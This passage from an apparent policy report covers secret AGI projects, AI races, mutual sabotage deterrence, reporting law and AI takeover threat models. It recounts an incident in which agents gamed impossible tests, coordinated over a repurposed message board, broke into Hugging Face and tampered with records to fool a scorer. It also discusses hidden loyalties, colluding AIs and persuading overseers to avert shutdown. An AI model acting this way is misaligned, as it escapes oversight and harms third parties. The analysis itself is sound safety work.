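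A state might not need to build anything, though, because it could hire an AI company. These companies are already investing a larger share of US national output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than nationalisation. A satellite photograph can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a successor. A sudden halt in publication, which alerted Flyorov to the American bomb project, would also reveal much less today, because the leading AI companies already keep their best algorithms secret for commercial reasons.

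Better algorithms also make the hardware easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, a system that needs 27,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in three years. Inspectors who looked only for very large sites would have to keep lowering their size threshold. By then, a system that small would normally be well behind the best, but a secret breakthrough could close the gap. Rivals might make the same discovery within a few years, as the American cryptographers did. That could be too late if the first project's AI systems were already doing a decade of research in a year.

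A state could therefore probably hide its work in existing data centres for months, perhaps years, but not a huge new construction programme. It would also find it easier to deceive its own public than a rival's intelligence service. This is bad for oversight, because foreign spies who discovered the project would have little reason to warn that public.

### Theft and provocation

The best argument for secrecy is that a thief who copies a model's weights gets the system without paying to develop it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies, but outsiders can't verify this sweeping claim. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. He wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring, secure workplaces and state protection for the data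 centres.

He also argues that theft makes a project less safe. A project that is well ahead can pause for a few months when its alignment tests look ambiguous, but if a rival has just copied its weights, it has lost the lead that would let it pause. Kwon and Casper explain that companies might still neglect security because the protections cost money and slow the work down, while the first company to automate its research gains an advantage that compounds.

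A second argument for secrecy is that announcing a crash programme might frighten other states into starting their own. Secrecy could postpone that reaction, but only if the programme stayed secret. The Soviet leaders learned about the American bomb anyway, and hearing about it from spies instead of from their ally is unlikely to have reassured them.

Most protection against theft does not require hiding the project's existence. A company can keep the weights on isolated machines and still tell a regulator what the system can do and what has gone wrong recently. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which treated openness as a set of separate choices. He thought that publishing source code, scientific ideas and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together, until the winner was whoever skipped every safety measure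 that caused a delay. He thought publishing safety techniques and goals would be beneficial, whether one cares mainly about people alive today or about all future generations. He also favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

Capabilities are the hardest information to disclose safely, because regulators need to know what a system can do, but a rival that learns the same thing may speed up its own work. Confidential reports would avoid much of this problem if the regulator could keep them secret.

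Bostrom also gave reasons to expect secrecy to slow research. Separate teams duplicate each other's work when they can't read about it, and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish because publishing builds their reputation. He was unsure of the overall effect, since companies may also invest less when competitors can copy their ideas for free. For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, slower research might be an advantage of secrecy.

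Even Aschenbrenner, who favors guarding the AGI project closely, wants more people to oversee it than oversaw the Manhattan Project. He notes that Congress and the Vice President did not know about that project, says "we probably shouldn't repeat that here", and suggests that the Senate should confirm the AGI project's key officials.

### Unreported incidents

Outsiders learned of the most serious known incident partly because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. If the agents had broken into only OpenAI's machines, no other company would have had an attack to disclose.

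An early sign of a misaligned successor could easily stay inside a secret project. For example, an agent might tamper with a training run, and staff might repair the damage the same afternoon. Other developers would learn nothing from it and might make the same mistake. In a classified government project, an engineer who warned them could be committing a crime.

Commercial secrecy has similar effects, even without the threat of prison. A company may fear lawsuits, regulation or embarrassment, and it may sincerely believe that a full account would help competitors. The people who decide whether an incident is serious enough to report are often the people it would embarrass. Outside critics have less to lose from an inconvenient answer, although their judgement is not always better.

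### AI-enabled coups

Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to turn up for work, and some attempts have failed because too few of them did. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
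- Developers could give a system a secret loyalty that ordinary tests do not reveal.
- A few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

Secrecy makes it much easier to hide an AI's loyalties and to keep exclusive access to its abilities. Independent examiners can't search for a hidden loyalty in a system they have never heard of, and nobody demands access to abilities they don't know exist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties, shared access for several institutions, and strict rules against misuse. An obedient system would be enough for a coup, as in *Life 3.0*.

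Aschenbrenner uses the danger of a coup as an argument for a state project. He thinks the chief executive of an AI company with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government without employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained American governments for centuries.

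That record deserves weight, but it comes from governments that depended on people who could refuse orders. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, a president may need no more cooperation to seize power than a chief executive would. Moving the project into government would then change who could seize power, but would not remove the danger. It would make a coup less likely only if legislators, courts and others outside the project could see what was happening and stop it, and secrecy makes that harder.

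A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks an attempted human takeover would also make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with great power and could not easily use other people to control them. This seems right, since a small conspiracy has few trusted members and can't bring in outside auditors. But no one has yet carried out such a coup, and estimates of its likelihood depend on abilities that no existing system has shown.

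### What is public about state projects

Both official bodies and essayists have called for a government project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended establishing a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project*. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast has not yet failed.

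Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. It is a policy task force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will coordinate federal work on AI and will not function as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do.

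"Super Intelligence" in the force's name need not mean more than AI. Five days before the force was announced, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). According to the same article, the force is expected to examine how AI-related hacks and other incidents are reported, which could help to uncover secrets as well as protect them.

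The choice of members shows how closely AI policy is now tied to national security. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, also heads the US intelligence agencies, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the other members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. If the government later started its own project, some of the people best placed to run it would already be working together, and they would report to the White House rather than Congress.

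None of these announcements is evidence of a secret AGI project, but the American government's announcements in 1944 did not mention that it was building an atomic bomb either. The lack of evidence is more reassuring about some kinds of project than others. A new trillion-dollar cluster would probably have left traces by now, but a small team with an unpublished algorithm and access to existing chips might not have.

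### What the law requires inside a company

Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules treated internal deployment in January 2026. One of the four, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), was only a bill.

| | Does it cover internal use? | What do authorities receive? | What can they miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, since a company's "own use" can count as putting a system into service | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on models that never reach the market |
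| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | The data behind the summaries, and developers they don't know about, since there is no register |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California, for models with a link to New York | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of large developers | The data behind the summaries, and what each developer runs internally |
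| AIREA (bill) | Partly, since developers would have to hand over material on request | Code, training data and weights, if they ask | Companies they don't know they should ask |

New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The European rules exempt systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development, but nobody has tested where the exemption ends. The bill would ban companies from deploying a system that breaks the rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could run a very capable system internally for years without triggering the ban.

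All four sets of rules work best when a system changes in distinct steps. A company might assess an internal model in January, then train it further every day in February, give it new tools and connect it to other models. By March it could be far more capable, even though no single change had seemed large enough to report. The European code and both state laws largely let the company decide which changes count.

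The deadlines are also suited to roughly the present pace of progress. If progress became ten times as fast, a quarterly summary would cover what now takes two and a half years, and even a report filed 15 days after an incident would come after the equivalent of five months of progress at today's pace (own arithmetic).

These rules offer little protection when the government itself is keeping the secret. The EU Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Confidential reports to the government can alert officials to a dangerous system that a company is hiding, but this won't work if those officials are helping to hide it.

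### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Companies would report what limits their research and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, to help assess how likely an intelligence explosion is. They would also report how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving, to help detect the start of an explosion. The reports would explain how companies decide to expand the internal use of research systems, where those systems influence important decisions, who oversees them and what has gone wrong.

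They also suggest that outsiders could evaluate systems before internal deployment, or that auditors could work inside the companies. The US nuclear regulator already keeps inspectors at power plants. An auditor inside a company might learn of a new system within days, which would remove most of the six-month delay. The public might still learn much less, as it did when Anthropic cut evidence from METR's study.

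Chan and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse new powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one. So they also want safeguards on the government's own AI, such as publishing the instructions that govern its behaviour and ensuring citizens have AI tools to detect and challenge unlawful uses. Sending reports to more than one institution would also help, because an official who wanted to suppress a warning would then have to persuade people outside the chain of command.

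Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The same provisions do not cover an engineer on another team who notices something odd in a training run. A highly automated project would also employ fewer people who could notice a problem.

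## What changes when several developers compete

A secret project is less of a threat if others can match what it builds. In the scenario, rivals fail to restrain the successor. This could happen if one developer gets too far ahead, or if close competitors push each other into taking risks.

### When a small lead becomes decisive

A developer would need more than a slightly better model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that overcomes all opposition. It would have to turn better AI into something its opponents could not withstand, and a state's opponents may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could do this and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the speed at which the leader could invent and field new weapons would matter more than any particular weapon.

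The growth equation gives an idea of how fast a short lead could widen. Suppose two projects have identical staff, chips and methods, but one started three months earlier. Both follow Chan and colleagues' example, in which λ−β is 0.39. Software quality is then proportional to 1/T^(1/0.39), where T is the number of months left before the equation reaches infinity. The follower always has three months more to go than the leader, so the leader's software is better by a factor of

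((T + 3) / T)^(1/0.39)

The table gives some values (own arithmetic).

| Months left for the leader (T) | Leader's pace, compared with the start | Leader's software quality, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | the same | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 3.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1.9 | 10 times | 11 times |

The follower is always three months behind, but by the last row that gap equals about three and a half doublings of software quality, which would have taken about 16 months at the initial pace. The leader could then run 11 times as many AI researchers as the follower on the same number of chips.

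The gap widens only if r is above 1. If λ−β is zero, the leader's software stays about 1.6 times as good. If λ−β is −0.2, the ratio falls from about 1.6 to below 1.2 over six years (own arithmetic). The gap also widens more slowly if improvements arrive in three-month rounds, as in the earlier example. The leader is then exactly one round ahead, so its software is 1.4 times as good after the first round and more than five times as good after the tenth.

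According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage in AI, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could let one country leap ahead. The calculation supports their reply if r is above 1 and the projects stay separate.

The projects probably wouldn't stay separate. A state that stole the leader's weights and training code could catch up overnight, at least until the leader's next improvement. Competitors also imitate each other. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But if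 progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The lag could also grow if the leader stopped releasing its best models, because competitors would have less to imitate.

Shared bottlenecks help the follower catch up. If software quality has a ceiling, the leader reaches it first and the follower gets there three months later. A lead could therefore be enormous for a few weeks and then almost disappear, so it matters whether the leader could do anything irreversible in the meantime. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments and new supply chains for specialised materials. A decisive lead in cyberspace could come sooner than one in missile defence, because more of the work is digital.

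### Why competitors cut corners

Fear of losing to a rival gives every developer a reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1−s.

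Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1−e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If all n teams are equally cautious, each wins with probability 1/n. When one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But if it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

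s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If this gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, teams are less cautious when there are more of them. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous, while reducing safety improves its chances as much as before.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives this report's own calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2.

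| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' abilities makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it would lose by being careful, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes fewer precautions. Teams that know no one's ability, including their own, have neither reason to take risks. When enmity is low and ability matters little, knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but complete ignorance is never worse than either. Lower enmity always helps. Halving it would reduce the risk for five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 per cent (own arithmetic).

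*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that losing teams take more risks. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that choose how much computing power to spend on research, and finds that adding competitors makes development faster and more dangerous. Each company gains from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With two companies, getting from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts takes about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With three it takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance, and with four or five it takes less than 15, with an 81 per cent chance. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons between these figures are results of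 the model.

### What rivals learn by watching each other

Armstrong and colleagues' result is not a general argument for secrecy, because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do, whereas real companies can watch each other and change course.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time but cannot start again. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops first knows that its rival will see this and follow. If detection is too slow, both may race until a disaster happens. When trust is only moderate, making detection faster can at first backfire, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so neither may want to go first. Very fast detection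 makes early stopping possible again.

Secrecy causes a similar problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. If a firm can hide its progress for a fixed time, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly. Seeing what a rival is doing can therefore help to end a race, even though knowing the rival's strength can make the race more dangerous. The same inspection would often reveal both the rival's actions and its strength.

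Whether firms race also depends on the level of danger. In the second of these models, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, while firms may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When the risk is high, racing at full speed regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium, even if each firm cares only about its own profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar for two states that choose between pausing and racing, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they race. If the states consider losing control of a superintelligence bad enough compared with the prize, pausing is in each one's own interest. The temptation to race is strongest when they are almost level. A clear leader may be willing to pause, but the state behind it might then try to overtake.

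Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and public opinion. One poll found that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But their model depends on how governments judge the danger, and a government that expected to win the race might judge it differently from its voters.

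### Would rival AIs check one another?

Competition could still protect people if the AIs kept each other in check. If one AI tried to seize control, others of similar ability might notice and could warn people or help them resist. Chan and colleagues point out that existing checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink the others. By the same reasoning, several AIs of similar ability should be safer than one that is far ahead.

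The opposite worry is that rival AIs would make a deal at people's expense, as Colossus and Guardian do. Even with different aims, two misaligned systems might each prefer a guaranteed share of the world's resources to a fight that either could lose, and both might find human control an obstacle. They would still have to trust each other to keep the bargain. Inspecting each other's weights might help, but nobody knows how to read a system's aims from them reliably.

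The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that AIs can cooperate without permission. But those agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so it is weak evidence that AIs from rival companies with conflicting aims would cooperate. There is also little evidence so far that AIs will police each other. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

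Having more systems helps only if they do not all fail together. If three AIs each had an independent 70 per cent chance of reporting a plot, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that none of them reported it. If similar training meant that either all three would report it or none would, that chance would be 30 per cent (own arithmetic). Leading companies use similar methods and copy one another's ideas, so their systems may share weaknesses. A warning would also be useless unless people could check it and still had the power to act on it.

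### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States might not wait to see whether a rival's AI became dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would act before a threatening project succeeded instead of retaliating after an attack.

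Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state could trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it, so each would want to stop the other's project. They think each probably could, since big data centres are hard to hide or bury, most AI companies have weak security, and chip supply chains are fragile. A state that expected sabotage would therefore have a reason to hold back or negotiate. The threats could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja think that fully automated AI research on a large scale would clearly justify sabotage. They want states to discuss what would justify it, allow inspections and avoid provocative efforts to make their projects immune to attack. The last recommendation conflicts with Aschenbrenner's call for much tighter security.

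Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, object that the threat may not deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a race, but they partly concede that it might not prevent one. Bombing a data centre would harm its owner much more than a voluntary halt, but it could also start a war.

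David Abecassis objects to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. The 17-month speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example would leave time for sabotage if rivals detected the project early. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a forum essay, argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely.

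MAIM works worst when projects are hidden. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers mutual sabotage stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. A state cannot threaten a project it has not discovered. If it only suspects one, it may attack a data centre that was serving ordinary customers, or attack early because it fears it won't get another chance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to such mistakes, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. That may be true, but MAIM would be a poor defence against a secret AGI.

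*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better protection made projects resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Governments would no longer have the milder responses that might let them signal concern without starting a war.

### One project or many

One way to reduce competition between developers is to merge their projects. Armstrong and colleagues considered merging the best way to reduce the number of teams, and it could also make the teams less hostile to each other. A single project could pause when a test went badly without worrying that a rival would overtake it.

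This works only if the project includes everyone who could compete. If the United States merged its AI companies, they would stop racing each other, but China would face one powerful American project instead of several. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against both a national "Manhattan Project" and an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Their account of deterrence implies that a national project would invite sabotage. An international one could avoid that if the main powers joined, but they would have to trust each other with the technology they most fear losing. Governments that trusted each other that much might be able to agree on limits without sharing a laboratory.

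Merging projects also concentrates power. Whoever ran the only project would be well placed to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. If its AI became misaligned, there might be no comparable system to help people resist it. Separate projects can compare safety results, and staff who object to one employer's decisions can work for another. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, one project gets its American rivals' hardware and people keep control, but only through a small committee.

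Governments could instead allow several projects and limit them all equally. Gan estimates that if a common rule set the share of computing power that the three companies could spend on research, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to build the final system, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 6 per cent. Such a rule would be close to a ban, because the companies could spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on making AI more capable. If the rule could delay the final system by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 per cent. The benefits also depend heavily on the assumed danger, since the strict rule would lower a risk of 25 per cent to about 4 per cent.

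In Gan's model, sharing everything would work as well as the strict rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger created by its own research, so all would slow down. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would also get whatever they published. Complete openness would remove the secrecy in the scenario but would also give dangerous abilities to people outside the race.

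### Attempts to slow down together

Several heads of AI companies say they would slow down if their competitors did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", according to Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

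In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the tools needed for such a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A limit on new research could indeed keep smaller competitors from catching up, but the danger from AI would remain just as serious.

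On 29 September the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put in place internal controls, a team to ensure they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention how fast the companies may develop AI.

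Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If all three companies in the model used 25 per cent of their computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though they would respond by racing faster. But the model assumes a fixed level of safety effort, so it cannot show whether audits would increase it.

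One company could also slow down alone and hope that the others followed. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cut its research to the level of the strict common rule, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. This would lower the chance of catastrophe to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that would come from applying the rule to everyone. That is still worth having, but a company might not slow down alone if it thought doing so could put it out of business.

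Coordination between companies also raises legal problems. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and the accord's regular meetings may already cause concern. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. A government that wanted companies to slow down together could specify which agreements it would allow, or set the limit itself.

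An agreement among American companies would not bind China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety much harder. A race could therefore weaken the trust and visibility both sides would need to end it. Chan and colleagues want states to start with smaller steps, such as sharing information about incidents and reporting agreed warning signs. They also recommend funding research on verifying international agreements, and preparing ways to pause particular AI research projects inside data centres.

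Verification would matter even if every participant intended to comply, because under an equal limit, anyone who secretly went faster would still get ahead. If progress is accelerating, the longer states take to agree on inspections, the more each could gain from a few months of undetected cheating.

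## What access to communications adds

However many developers there are, a successor running in a data centre needs some connection to the outside world to affect it. In every version of the scenario, that connection includes communications, but "a hold on communications" can mean several things, some much more dangerous than others.

An AI has access to a channel if it can send or receive messages through it. It has influence if its messages change what people believe or do. It has control if it can decide which messages arrive, or alter them on the way. People depend on a channel, or on an AI that runs it, if they can't manage without it for long. These can occur separately. A customer-service chatbot exchanges messages with many people but has little influence over them. A spam filter sends no messages but controls which ones its users see. A hospital may depend on a telephone network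 that has no AI in it.

In the scenarios, an AI uses communications to reach beyond the site where it runs, coordinate many copies, persuade people, and hinder a joint human response. Reaching out and coordinating require only access, while persuasion requires influence. Hindering a response usually requires control of some channel, or people so dependent on the AI that they hesitate to disconnect it.

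### Reaching beyond the original site

An AI can act on distant computers while its weights stay on its developer's machines. In that case, the developer can stop it by switching those machines off. If copies of the weights are also running elsewhere, switching off the originals is not enough.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 did so remotely, and they still relied on OpenAI to keep them running. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the attack escalated on 11 July. By the next morning, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

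Agents that could keep themselves running elsewhere would be much harder to stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models. A copy would still need suitable chips, and those needed for the largest models are expensive and fairly easy for their owners to monitor. This protection weakens as better software reduces the hardware needed.

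### Coordinating many copies

A shared channel would let a thousand copies of an AI divide up a task, pass on discoveries and agree on a plan instead of working separately. Rival AIs would also need a channel to make a deal.

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of such unauthorised coordination. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents and had accidentally made some of their tests impossible. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those stuck on the impossible tests. They noticed traces of one another in a system OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and turned it into a message board. Over five days, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the intrusion.

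The agents developed a rough organisation. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tests because the results would help the group. The group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but it also duplicated work and sometimes broke down into conflicts.

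The agents' motive was much narrower than in the stories. The investigators concluded that the agents wanted to pass their tests and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they tampered with their own records to fool the scorer as well, not people. The agents recognised that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort and because they tended to help their peers.

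This makes the incident poor evidence that present systems want power, but better evidence that a large group of agents can do serious harm without wanting power. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, so hardly any acted as a check on the rest. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of activity, and inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reveal why they acted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

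In *AI 2027*, people begin to regain control by locking Agent-4's shared memory, but the July incident suggests that such a channel could be harder to find than to close.

### Persuading people

Tegmark's Prometheus sways the public through news channels, but an AI could also talk to people one at a time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policies from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

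| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the comparison group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and had the chance to win a £1,000 prize. Most of them practised against the AI, studied what it would have said in their place, and returned for a second round, but the AI still beat them by about four points. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments scored above the AI's average.

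The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and the total number of these claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

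The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

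An AI that wanted to keep public support for years would therefore need to keep talking to people, but one trying to avoid a shutdown might need to change an official's mind only until the end of a meeting. One changed vote on the committee in *AI 2027* would have produced a tie.

The experiment was very different from that committee's situation, however. The participants were paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy. An official deciding whether to switch off a dangerous system would have colleagues to consult and, ideally, a reason to distrust the system's advice. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it needs to persuade, because messaging systems check who their users are. Their results suggest that a simple precaution would be to limit how much and how fast an AI can write to the people who oversee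 it. They would then have fewer false claims to check, though the claims would be no easier to spot.

### Hindering a joint response

People who want to stop a dangerous AI have to find out what is happening, agree on what to do and carry it out. The AI could hinder them by interrupting their communications or making them doubt what they hear. No AI has done this to a whole society, but accidents show how much a response can depend on a single network.

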